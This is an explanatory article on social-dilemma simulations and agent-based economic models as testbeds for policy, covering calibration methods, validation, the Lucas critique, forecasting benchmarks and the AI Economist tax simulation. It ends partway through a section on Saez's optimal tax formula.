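# Social-dilemma simulations as testbeds for AI policy: calibration, validity and transfer to real markets

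## What these simulations are and what it means for one to be valid

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if everyone does. Overfishing and burning fossil fuels are examples. Price competition is also a social dilemma for the sellers. Together they would earn more at high prices, but each has a reason to undercut the rest. In this case, though, the public benefits when the sellers fail to cooperate.

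Researchers build simulated economies, climate negotiations and markets around such dilemmas to study public policy, the rules that a government or other authority sets. Most of these are agent-based models, which compute the behaviour of a whole system from the actions of many individual actors. The actors are often learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn rewards instead of following rules written by a programmer. In newer work, they may be LLM agents, which use a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) to choose actions based on a written description of the situation.

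In this field, "AI policy" can mean either a public rule that an AI system designs inside a simulation or a public rule that applies to AI systems. An example of the first is an income tax that a program selects because it leaves simulated households best off, and an example of the second is a ban on certain pricing software. The two need different evidence, because a tax has to work on people, whereas researchers can sometimes test a rule for pricing software on the software itself, running it in the laboratory much as a firm would. Machine-learning papers also call an agent's rule for choosing actions its "policy", but "strategy" is plainer and avoids confusion with government policy.

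### From a payoff table to a simulated world

The smallest social dilemma has two players with two actions each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example, each player either cooperates or defects (acts selfishly) without knowing what the other will do. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give it these payoffs, with player 1's number first:

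| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 earns one more point by defecting, whatever player 2 does. Defecting earns 4 points instead of 3 if player 2 cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if player 2 defects. Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 1 point each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

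Game theorists label the four payoffs R (the reward for mutual cooperation, here 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1), T (the temptation to exploit a cooperator, 4) and S (the "sucker's" payoff, 0). A table counts as a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when players have at least one motive to defect: greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The condition on 2R rules out games in which players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both greed and fear.

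The idea also applies to larger groups. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) requires that the group's total reward rises whenever a member switches to cooperation, that each member can gain by defecting in some circumstances, and that everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. In the public goods game, a standard example, each player has one dollar and can put any part of it into a common fund. The fund is multiplied by some factor and split equally among all players. With ten players and a factor of 3, each dollar contributed returns three dollars to the group, of which the contributor gets 30 cents.

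A payoff table leaves out time, place and skill. In a fishery, for example, cooperation consists of many small acts rather than a single decision. It comes in degrees, and each crew sees only part of what the others do. Leibo and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced the sequential social dilemma to capture these features, and later simulations descend from it. At every time step, the simulated world has a state, such as the positions of apples and players. Each agent observes part of the state and takes an action, such as a step forward. The program then computes the next state and gives each agent a reward, a number that represents whatever the agent is trying to get. This set-up is called a Markov game. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) divides it into an environment, which the researchers write, and agents, which usually begin with random behaviour.

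Learning from reward in this way is called reinforcement learning. In the 2017 experiments each agent kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrected the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The term in brackets measures how far off the old estimate was, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects at once. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally takes a random one to explore.

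In Gathering, one of the two games in those experiments, two agents collect apples worth one point each. An agent can also fire a beam, which earns no points itself but removes the rival for a while after two hits. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired little where apples regrew quickly and a great deal where apples were scarce. The researchers then paired peaceful agents with aggressive ones and used their average rewards to fill in a payoff table. Most of the tables that met the social-dilemma inequalities were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

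The other game, Wolfpack, pays two wolves more if both are close to the prey when it is captured. It also yielded Prisoner's Dilemmas, among other types. Yet enlarging the agents' neural networks increased defection in Gathering and reduced it in Wolfpack. The difficult skill in Gathering is aiming at a rival, while in Wolfpack it is hunting together. The same change can therefore have opposite effects in two worlds with the same kind of payoff table, so anyone modeling a real fishery has to know which world it resembles. The experiments could not settle that, because they involved only artificial agents in invented worlds.

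A social-dilemma simulation is a stylised environment, which means it keeps only the features its designers think matter. But *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, an early DeepMind summary for general readers, presented simulation as a way to test policies and interventions, and named the economy, traffic and the health of the planet as systems it might help to control.

In Willis and colleagues' version of the game Commons Harvest, apples regrow faster the more of them remain in a patch, and an empty patch stays empty. Groups of two to four learning agents kept the orchard alive, but groups of five to seven stripped it, leaving every agent poorer. The threshold of five depends on the size of the map and the speed of regrowth. Both come from the game's design, so the threshold doesn't show how many fishing licences a regulator should issue.

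### What researchers can fit, and how they check it

Data can inform three parts of a simulator: the physical or economic background, the agents' aims, and the agents' behaviour. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) uses as a test case a tax model that has all three. Its background includes a formula that derives wages from the economy's capital and labour, with an exponent of 1/3 on their ratio. Its households aim to maximise log c − h^(1+ζ)/(1+ζ), where c is consumption, h is hours of work, and ζ sets how steeply the burden of extra hours grows. Their behaviour is the hours and savings they choose.

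In that model, agents learn their behaviour. *Policy-focused Agent-based Modeling using RL Behavioral Models* (2020) lists rules of thumb and regressions on past data as the usual sources of behaviour, and offers reinforcement learning as an alternative. So when researchers call a simulator "calibrated", they may mean only part of it. For example, a model may reproduce the national accounts very closely even if nobody has measured the preferences it assigns to households.

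Calibration means choosing a simulator's parameters so that its inputs or outputs match observed data. Evans and colleagues write it as a search for the parameters θ that maximise −|m − φ|, where m is a simulator output, such as a market price, and φ is the measured value. They point out that designing a tax has the same mathematical form, with θ as the tax schedule and the sum of the households' rewards as the quantity to maximise. The software can be almost the same for both tasks, but researchers can compare a calibrated price with recorded prices and have no such record for a tax that no one has levied.

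Validating a simulation means checking it against evidence that was not used to calibrate it. The most common way is an out-of-sample test, which compares the model's predictions with data from another period or place. *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2016) reviews 43 papers on how new products and practices spread and finds that rigorous validation of this kind is uncommon. Several farming models had passed tests that used the same data as their calibration. Zhang and Vorobeychik recommend fitting a model to the earlier part of a record and testing it on the later part, for individuals as well as for totals. They are wary of models fitted to totals alone, because many different parameter settings can produce similar totals.

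What matters most to a government is transfer, meaning whether a result from the simulator also holds in the real setting it represents. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) explains that ordinary accuracy tests cannot establish this, because nobody observes the outcome of a policy that a government did not choose. The paper also warns that once a simulated figure enters the official record, later modellers may calibrate against it as though it were an observation.

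A robustness audit systematically checks whether a result survives reasonable changes in how the researchers built the simulation, and it needs no outside data. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They changed only the layout of the text describing the player's character, from prose to a list or a table with the same content. This shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in one language model, while the same change shifted it by 1 point in another. They argue that audits should be strictest when a simulation is meant to guide policy. Passing an audit is only limited evidence that a simulation is valid, though, because a result can be stable and still wrong about people.

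### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas explained why a model can forecast well and still mislead a government. The equations of an economic model summarise decisions, such as how much households spend and what firms charge. People base those decisions partly on what they expect, and a new public policy changes what they have reason to expect. The policy therefore changes the equations the analyst is using to predict its effect. Lucas concluded that the models of the day could not validly compare policies, however well they fitted past data or forecast the near future.

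One of his cases was the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each mistakes part of a general price rise for extra demand for its own goods. Then:

output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

As long as inflation averages 2%, sellers expect 2%, and an analyst finds a stable relation between inflation and output in the data. If b is 0.5, for example, output is 1% above normal in a year of 4% inflation. A government that trusts this relation and aims for 4% every year gets the extra output only until sellers come to expect 4%. After that, inflation no longer exceeds what sellers expect on average, so output averages its normal level.

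Simulations whose agents follow fixed rules are open to the same objection. Evans and colleagues address it by letting the agents observe the public rule and learn a strategy that depends on it, so that their behaviour changes when the tax does. The AI Economist, an earlier simulator for designing taxes, used the same approach. However, only the agents' behaviour adapts, while the modeller still fixes their aims and parts of the background. It is also not obvious that agents trained through millions of steps of trial and error in software end up behaving as people do after living with a tax for a few years.

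*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) makes a similar case for LLM agents. Economists have long distrusted simulations in which the researcher is "both judge and jury", programming the agents and then watching them do as programmed. A language model is outside the researcher's direct control and can reason about a change in its circumstances, so it should be less exposed to the critique. It does seem to respond flexibly, but the 76-point swing that Ye and colleagues found gives some reason to doubt that it responds as people would.

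The critique may not apply to small departures from past policy. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) revives an argument that these may go unnoticed for long enough that the old relations still hold. Lucas had already rejected the general hope that behaviour always adjusts slowly, pointing out that spending habits change at once when the government announces an income tax surcharge as temporary. The two positions are compatible if the departure is small and unannounced, but a new climate treaty or a redesigned tax system is large and publicly announced.

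### Ten players and two models

*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) says the main response to distrust of policy simulations with LLM agents has been to bring the simulations closer to human data. This helps only up to a point, as a made-up case shows.

Ten players play repeated rounds of a public goods game. The record contains only the group's average contribution, which has been 50% in every round. In model A, five players always give everything and five never give anything. In model B, each player gives whatever share the group averaged in the previous round, so the average stays at 50%. Both models fit the record perfectly. Both also pass an out-of-sample test on later rounds if nothing disturbs the game, because each predicts 50% again.

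Now suppose an authority picks two players at random and makes them give everything. Both models still give the same expected contribution. In model A, on average one of the two used to give nothing, so the expected contribution rises from 50% to 60%, though a particular draw can leave it at 50% or raise it to 70%. In model B, the two give 100% and the other eight match the previous 50%, which makes (2 × 100 + 8 × 50) / 10 = 60%.

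The two models' results differ from the second round. In model A, the free players ignore the others, so the average stays at 60%. In model B, the eight free players match the first-round average of 60%, which raises the average to 68%, and in the third round they match 68%. If x(t) is the average in round t, with 1 standing for 100%, then x(t+1) = 0.2 + 0.8x(t), where the 0.2 comes from the two compelled players. The gap between the average and full contribution therefore shrinks by a fifth each round.

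| Round after the new rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (expected) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 68% | 74% | 84% | 95% | 100% |

With one dollar per player and a factor of 3, the rule adds two dollars a round to the group's total in model A and, in the long run, ten dollars a round in model B. If enforcement costs five dollars a round, the rule produces a net loss in model A and a long-run net gain in model B. Repealing it after ten rounds would return model A to 50% but leave model B at about 95%. A good fit is therefore not enough to establish what effect an intervention will have. This is a mild case, since neither model includes players who react to the rule itself, for example by giving less because others now have to give more.

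The process in model B corresponds to the "social learning channel" described in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019), in which a policy shifts collective behaviour and individuals then conform to that behaviour. Choosing between A and B means deciding whether that channel operates, which the average alone cannot show. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) make the general point in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that reproducing a pattern shows one way it could arise, but not how it does arise. In an example they take from the philosophy of science, two sticks with logarithmic scales will multiply numbers correctly, but most people do not multiply that way. They allow that if a policy has already been tried, comparing the simulation with the outcome may be enough. For an untried policy, the argument has to rest on the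 mechanism. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) likewise asks researchers to treat a match with aggregate human data as insufficient evidence.

More detailed data help only if they are of the right kind. Individual records would distinguish A from B, since A has players giving 0% and 100%, while all ten players in B give 50%. But they would not distinguish B from a model C in which each player gives 50% out of habit. C matches B player by player, yet under the new rule it stays at 60%, as A does. To tell B from C, a researcher needs records from a period when some outside cause changed the average, or a trial of the rule that lasts more than one round.

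## Economic models fitted to data: how calibration is done and tested

Calibration has gone furthest in agent-based models of national economies and housing markets. Statistical offices count the households and firms that these models represent and publish quarterly figures that researchers can compare with the models' output. Researchers who built games like Gathering and Commons Harvest had no such counts or figures to use.

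Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, classify economic models on two scales. One is whether data determine only the parameters that apply to the whole model, such as a central bank's inflation target, or also the characteristics of each agent. The other is whether the output must match summary statistics, such as average unemployment, or follow a recorded series from quarter to quarter. They call a model "data-driven" if it uses agent-level data, follows a recorded series, or does both.

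The builders of most macroeconomic models before 2015 usually drew the starting values of firms and households from theoretical distributions, and aimed for a simulated economy with realistic general features, such as a plausible spread of firm sizes. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, consider matching such features a weak test, because a model with enough free parameters can produce almost any pattern.

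### From census records to simulated households

Poledna and colleagues built a full-scale model of Austria in which each agent represents one person or one organisation. The country has about 8.8 million inhabitants and more than half a million registered businesses. The researchers took the number of economically inactive people (4,130,385) from the census and the average income tax rate (21.3%) from government accounts. They used input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to set the amounts of materials and services that firms in 62 industries need for each unit of output. Before each forecast, they reset the model so that its GDP and the size of its industries equal the official figures for a chosen quarter.

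Much of the work is making data sources agree. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe a US spending survey that did not ask about imputed rent, the rent homeowners would pay if they did not own their homes. National accounts count imputed rent as consumption, so the modellers had to adjust the simulated households' spending, partly by ad hoc assumptions, to match the national total. In Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona's experience, a project may need more code to reconcile its data than to run the model itself.

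Researchers can also read some behaviour directly from records. If sellers typically cut the asking price of a flat by 5% after two months without a sale, the modeller can write that figure into the program. But a survey that records a family's savings and mortgage does not show how the family would react to a higher interest rate. Researchers have to estimate the parameters for such reactions by comparing the simulation's output with recorded data.

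### Searching for the remaining parameters

The most common approach is simulated minimum distance. The modeller picks some target statistics, runs the simulation with many different parameter settings, and keeps the setting whose statistics come closest to the observed ones:

θ̂ = argmin f(θ), where f(θ) = Σ wₖ [mₖ(θ) − mₖ]²

Here θ is a setting of the parameters, mₖ(θ) is the k-th statistic in the simulated data, mₖ is the same statistic in the real data, and wₖ is the weight the modeller gives that statistic. "Argmin" means the setting that makes f smallest. With a single statistic, this amounts to the search that Evans and colleagues described.

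The weights can decide the result. Suppose that unemployment has averaged 5.0% with a standard deviation of 1.0, and that a modeller is comparing two settings:

| | Average | Standard deviation | Distance, equal weights | Distance, weights 4 and 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 5.0 | 1.0 | | |
| Setting A | 5.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 6.41 |
| Setting B | 5.6 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 1.69 |

Setting A fits better if both statistics count equally. But a short record may give a more precise estimate of the standard deviation than of the average, so modelers usually divide each squared gap by the variance of the statistic's sampling error. If those variances are 0.25 for the average and 0.04 for the standard deviation, the weights are 4 and 25, and setting B fits better.

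The choice of statistics matters at least as much. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona give the example of a labour-market model in which fitting only to unemployment and wages may reveal little about how hard people look for work. Adding the length of job searches and the share of vacancies filled makes search effort easier to identify.

With real data, nobody can check whether a method has found the right parameters, because nobody knows them. *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (Platt, 2019) therefore used artificial data from models with known parameters and tested whether each method could recover them. One of the models was a random series whose volatility rose from 0.1 to 0.2 partway through. The method of simulated moments, which chooses parameters so that statistics such as the variance match between the simulation and the data, estimated both volatilities at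 1.0, the highest value allowed. The search had found the closest match, but the statistics described the series as a whole, so they could not separate the calm part from the volatile part.

### Estimating a range of plausible parameters

A single best setting also hides how many others would have done almost as well. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every setting instead:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) × p(θ)

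The prior, p(θ), expresses what the modeller believed about the setting θ before seeing the data y. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability that the model would produce those data under that setting. Combining the two gives the posterior, p(θ | y). For most agent-based models nobody can compute the likelihood, because that requires adding up the probabilities of every chain of random events, among thousands of agents, that would produce the data.

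Simulation-based inference avoids the calculation by running the model many times. Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, draw a setting from the prior, run the simulation and store the setting with the output x. After a million draws, they train a neural network q on the stored pairs. The network takes an output and returns a probability distribution over the settings that might have produced it. Training minimises

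L = −E[log q(θ | x)]

which is large when the network gives a low probability to the setting that really produced the output. The researchers then give the trained network the real data, and it returns an approximate posterior.

One of their parameters measures how far firms limit their production plans to what their current workforce can make, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). For Austria, the posterior had a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the data ruled out both extremes but left a fairly wide range. A posterior covers only the parameters of one model, so it does not show whether a model with different rules might fit equally well, as in the ten-player example.

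In Platt's comparison, an earlier Bayesian method came closest to the true parameters in five of seven tests on simple models. Platt then applied it to a model of the UK housing market with about 100 parameters. It recovered four of them well. When Platt used it to estimate 19 at once, 11 estimates had errors within 15% of the range searched, but five had errors above 35%. The method used only one of the model's output series, and more series might have helped. But the housing model itself generated the artificial data, so its rules were exactly right, which would not be the case when fitting a real housing market.

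Bayesian methods have not been shown to be better in general. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona cite a later comparison by Carrella, which covered 41 models and found that no method was clearly best. They advise modellers to worry more about the choice of statistics.

### Forecasting tests

Poledna and colleagues tested their Austrian model out of sample. They calibrated it separately to each of 39 quarters between early 2010 and late 2019, and averaged 500 runs from each quarter to forecast up to 12 quarters ahead. They compared its forecasts with those of other models, including statistical models that extrapolate from past figures and a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a type commonly used by central banks in which households and firms optimise given their expectations. They concluded that their model was competitive with these, and they believe it was the first agent-based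 model to be so.

Wiese and colleagues extended that model with a housing market, more detailed households and several banks, and reduced the scale to one agent for every 1,000 real ones. They fitted seven parameters to data from 1990 to early 2013, then made forecasts for 38 countries from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017. They used as the benchmark an AR(1) model, which predicts next quarter's growth from this quarter's growth alone. They also ran the model by Poledna and colleagues for all 38 countries. The table gives each model's forecast error relative to the AR(1) model, so a negative number means a smaller error than the benchmark's.

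| | 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDP:** Poledna and colleagues | +3% | +9% | +10% |
| **GDP:** Wiese and colleagues | −41% | −43% | −62% |
| **Inflation:** Poledna and colleagues | +2% | −2% | −2% |
| **Inflation:** Wiese and colleagues | −44% | −50% | −63% |
| **Investment:** Poledna and colleagues | −30% | −28% | −31% |
| **Investment:** Wiese and colleagues | −62% | −57% | −58% |

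The AR(1) model's typical error for GDP was 0.007 one quarter ahead and 0.011 three years ahead. Although simple, the model is a meaningful benchmark. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) cites evidence that DSGE models have done no better than simple benchmarks more than one quarter ahead.

The improvement is large, but the test has some limits. Wiese and colleagues scored each of 1,000 runs separately and took the median error, which favors a model whose runs vary little, even if its average forecast is no better. All the forecasts start after the 2008 financial crisis. When they compared the two agent-based models by the probability each gave the recorded data, theirs scored higher about 65% of the time, a narrower lead than the table suggests. The older model was competitive in the country it was built for, but when extended to 38 countries it forecast GDP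 slightly worse than a one-line formula.

An accurate GDP forecast is also limited evidence that a model describes behaviour correctly. In the Austrian model, firms and households predict growth and inflation with AR(1) rules that they re-estimate every quarter, and these predictions drive the economy's growth over two or three years. Part of the model's forecasting ability therefore comes from these statistical rules, and would remain even if the rules for hiring or lending were wrong.

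Crises are a harder test, because the future differs more from the past. Hommes and Poledna built a similar model for the euro area which, according to the Unassuming Economist's *Forecasting economic crises*, predicts the onset of the Great Recession without any outside shock, but they designed it knowing that the recession had happened. Pichler and colleagues, by contrast, published their forecast of the fall in British output in the second quarter of 2020 before the official figures came out. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona report that it was more accurate than the forecasts of most public and private institutions. The model behind the forecast took the government's restrictions on each industry as given and calculated how the losses would spread through supply chains.

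### Mortgages and inflation

Mortgage lending can create a social dilemma. A household that borrows more can outbid its rivals for a house, but if every household borrows more, prices rise and they all end up with larger debts. Suppose each household has saved $30,000. If banks lend up to 90% of a home's value, a household can bid $300,000, but a 10% fall in prices then wipes out its savings. If banks lend only up to 80%, it can bid $150,000 and would keep half its savings after the same fall. Regulators can cap the loan-to-value ratio, which is the share of a home's value that a bank lends.

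In 2012, Geanakoplos and colleagues tested loan-to-value limits in a model of the housing market in Washington, D.C. They first checked that the model reproduced the boom and bust of 1997 to 2009 under the policies in force at the time, then reran those years with different policies. In the model, stricter loan-to-value limits did much more to prevent the bubble than higher interest rates, which had little effect. Several central banks have since used and extended the model.

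Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona trust the model's policy results because it reproduced what happened. This justifies some confidence, especially since interest rates and lending terms both changed during those years, so the data cover more than a calm market. But the data come from one city, where many things changed together, and a model that gave interest rates a larger role might have reproduced the same history.

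Central banks have also taken up the Austrian model. The Bank of Canada extended it into CANVAS, and the Bank of Italy's *BeforeIT.jl* (2025) provides fast software for models of this type. An application to Canada attributed post-pandemic inflation first to higher input costs, then to expectations of further inflation, and finally to demand from other firms as the economy reopened. The cause of inflation matters to a central bank because higher interest rates can restrain demand but cannot make imported parts cheaper.

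Wiese and colleagues' calibration shows that a forecasting test may reveal little about the causes of inflation. In their model, a firm could raise its price because it expected producer prices in general to rise, because demand for its own goods was strong, or because its own costs had gone up. They tested versions with and without each of the last two reasons and kept the one that best matched GDP growth from 1990 to 2013. In all 38 countries, that version left out both. Its firms ignore their own costs when they set prices, although rising costs were the first cause of inflation in the Canadian analysis. The two results come from different models and periods, so they do not strictly conflict. But an analyst who chose this version for its better forecasts and used it to estimate the effect of a carbon tax would be assuming that a firm that pays the tax does not pass it on.

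### Fixed rules and learning agents

The agents in these models adapt only partly. The Austrian households update their forecasts of growth and inflation, but they always plan to spend 94% of their expected disposable income on consumption. A temporary tax surcharge, which is Lucas's example, would therefore make them cut their spending this quarter as much as a permanent tax would.

Learning agents could tell the two taxes apart if researchers trained them under both. A household rewarded for consumption over its whole lifetime would learn to draw on savings until a temporary tax ends. However, researchers usually assume the reward function and rarely check the agents' choices against records of what households did. A modeller studying a new public policy often has to choose between fixed behaviour that fits past data and flexible behaviour that nobody has compared with real people.

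Calibration is difficult partly because it takes so much computing power. Chopra (2025), in *Large Population Models*, points out that simulations with millions of agents have relied on simple rules for agents' behavior, while simulations with LLM agents have had only 25 to 1,000 agents. Chopra lets simulated people in similar circumstances share a decision process, and writes the simulation so that a computer can calculate how each parameter affects the output. For a model of New York City's 8.4 million residents, this cut calibration time from 100,000 hours to 20 minutes.

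Chopra argues that such models address the Lucas critique because they explicitly represent how people react to their circumstances. This holds only if the modelled reactions are correct. For example, Chopra considers whether a stimulus payment would lead people to isolate more during an epidemic. A model can include a term for that effect, but estimating it requires data on how people responded to earlier payments. Faster calibration makes such data easier to use, but the data still have to come from elsewhere.

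### Recovering the rules of invented societies

Researchers studying a real society cannot compare the rules they infer with the true ones. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme called Ground Truth in which this comparison was possible. *GT*, DARPA's summary of the programme, says little is known about how accurate social science methods are, or whether the connections they find are causal or only correlations.

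Four teams each built an artificial society: a city, a system of competing political groups, a region facing hurricanes and a state in civil conflict. Two other teams, led by the University of Chicago and Johns Hopkins University, studied these societies without knowing how they worked. They could request surveys, records and experiments, but only through an intermediary. In each of three rounds, they had to explain what caused what, predict what would happen, and prescribe actions to achieve a given goal.

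To grade the explanations, the builders drew a diagram of every variable in their program, with an arrow for each causal link between variables. Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2022), in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?*, report that between 50% and 100% of the variables the two teams named existed in the program, but that the teams found only 6% to 62% of the program's variables. The teams did worse on the causal links, finding at most 27% of the true ones, and at least 57% of the links they proposed were wrong.

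Their success at prescribing did not closely follow their success at explaining or predicting:

| World and round | Team | True causal links found | Predictions in acceptable range | Prescriptions in acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, round 2 | Chicago | 12% | 35% | 100% |
| City, round 2 | Johns Hopkins | 11% | 4% | 100% |
| Political groups, round 3 | Chicago | 15% | 50% | 33% |
| Political groups, round 3 | Johns Hopkins | 15% | 75% | 83% |

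Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022), in *Does big data serve policy?*, describe how the Chicago team did so well in the city. The task was to pick 200 residents who would form as many friendships as possible if everyone else left. A random group averaged 5.05 friends. The team had four trial runs. In the first three, it chose residents by age, education and income, by other characteristics that might affect friendship, and by how close together they lived. None of these groups averaged more than 6.4. In the fourth, it picked clusters of homes whose residents already had many friends, and the average rose to 15.04. The team submitted a slightly altered version of this group, which scored 14.10.

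The team had therefore found one strong cause but did not understand most of the others. It had also tested its idea on the same society that the idea was meant to change. All four ideas had seemed reasonable in advance, and the team learned which one worked only by running the trials.

Other mistakes came from assuming that the invented people resembled real ones. A variable called "has Child" meant only that a resident had higher expenses, though its name suggested families. In the conflict world, the Chicago team assumed that everyone pursued stable goals, but the agents' goals changed with experience. In the city, the team never discovered that the program had a separate process for eating, because eating seemed too obvious to ask about. That process was crucial to how disease spread in the third round.

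More data did not reliably help. A third team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, analysed first the data that the other two had collected in the first round, then the complete records. With the complete records, the share of true causal links it found rose from about 15% to 26% in the hurricane world, but fell from 3–5% to 2% in the world of political groups. Across the programme, Naugle and colleagues found no significant relation between the amount of data a team collected and its scores. They had few cases to compare, and several features of the worlds changed between rounds, so the programme does not prove that extra data are useless.

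Economists who fit a model to a country cannot look up the true causal links and can rarely run experiments. They write most of the links into the model, and calibration then adjusts the strength of some of them. Many plausible links turned out to be wrong in the artificial societies, so a government would have good reason to try a policy on a small scale first, even when the model used to choose it fits the national accounts closely.

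## Tax and pandemic rules designed in the AI Economist

Households in the Austrian model follow the same spending rule whatever the government does. The AI Economist, a framework that researchers at Harvard University and the software company Salesforce first published in 2020, replaces such fixed rules with learning. A simulated government tries out public rules and shifts towards those that raise its measure of social welfare, while the actors subject to them learn how to respond.

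The researchers applied the AI Economist framework to income tax and to the COVID-19 pandemic. In the tax simulation, a few taxpayers build houses in a small invented world. They learn, but almost nothing about them comes from data. The pandemic simulation models the United States and is fitted to records of deaths and unemployment. Only the governments in it learn, while the public behaves according to equations estimated from 2020 data.

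### A government that learns along with its taxpayers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) uses two-level reinforcement learning. Agents on the lower level learn how to earn money under the current tax rates, while a "social planner" on the upper level, representing the government, learns which rates to set given how the agents behave. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 time steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets the rates using data on the agents' possessions and on market prices, but not on the agents' skills. The agents observe the rates, then work and trade for the year. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among them. After many such runs, the learning algorithm adjusts the agents towards actions that raised their own reward, and the planner towards rates that raised social welfare.

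Training is unstable because the planner and the agents learn at the same time. If the planner raises a tax rate, some work may no longer be worth the effort, and the agents have to relearn. Their new behaviour then changes which rates work best. Agents that have not yet learned to earn much can also lose more through effort and tax than they gain, and may end up doing nothing.

In the journal version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by training in stages. The agents first learn in a world without taxes, where the penalty for effort rises gradually. Taxes then start with a maximum rate of 10%, which slowly rises to 100%. For a while the program makes the planner choose almost at random, so that the agents meet many tax schedules before the planner begins to favour some. The planner started to improve after about 30 million of the one billion steps.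 When the researchers let it choose freely much sooner, it failed to improve, partly because it was learning from agents that still behaved badly.

### A world of wood, stone and houses

The details of the tax world come from Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a preprint also called *The AI Economist*. Four agents move around a grid of 25 by 25 squares and collect wood and stone, which they can sell to each other for coins. One unit of each makes a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill, which never changes. Each action costs effort: 0.21 units for moving or gathering, 0.05 for trading and 2.1 for building. An agent tries to maximise

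u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

where C is the number of coins it has after tax and L is its total effort. The parameter η, set at 0.23, makes an extra coin worth less to an agent that already has many. To an agent with 1,000 coins, one more is worth about 0.2 units. A house that pays 22 coins is therefore worth about 4.5 units, twice the effort of building it. A house that pays 10 coins is worth about 2.0, slightly less than the effort. Skilled agents therefore have reason to go on building when unskilled ones do not. In training, the skilled agents did become builders, and the unskilled ones learned to gather materials and sell them, although nobody had programmed these roles.

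The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the researchers copied the brackets from the 2018 US tax schedule at one coin per $1,000. With four agents and a rate of 50%, an agent that earns an extra coin keeps half of it and gets back a quarter of the tax as its equal share of the revenue, for a total of 62.5%. The other three share the remaining 37.5%. Work therefore resembles a contribution in the public goods game, since each agent bears all the effort of its work but shares the income. The tax reduces inequality, but it also creates a social dilemma. If all four agents had the same skill, each would work less than would be best for the group.

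For most experiments, the researchers defined social welfare as equality multiplied by productivity. Equality runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all own the same amount, and productivity is the total number of coins earned. In the 2020 experiments, learned taxes raised equality by 47% compared with an untaxed economy and lowered productivity by 11%, so the product rose by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). Under this measure, a 10% gain in equality is worth as much as a 10% gain in total income. That weighting is a value judgement by the researchers, and the planner was trained to maximize the resulting measure. Their other measure adds up the agents' utilities and gives more weight to poorer agents.

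The only outside data Zheng and colleagues used in the simulation was the spread of US incomes in 2018. They adjusted skills and effort costs until the trained agents' incomes had roughly the same spread. They list the lack of grounding in real-world data among the simulation's weaknesses.

### The check against Saez's formula

In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula for the best tax rates in a simple economy where each person decides only once how much to work:

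τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) × e(z))

Here τ(z) is the marginal rate at income z, the share of the next coin that goes in tax. G(z) is the average weight the government gives to people who earn more than z. A government that cares mainly about the poor has a low G and sets high rates. The term a(z) is large when many people earn about z and few earn more. A higher rate at z would then discourage many people and collect money from few. The elasticity e(z) is the percentage by which income rises when the share that people keep rises by 1%. For example, if G is 0.2, a is 2 and e is 0.4, the best rate is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8), or 50%.

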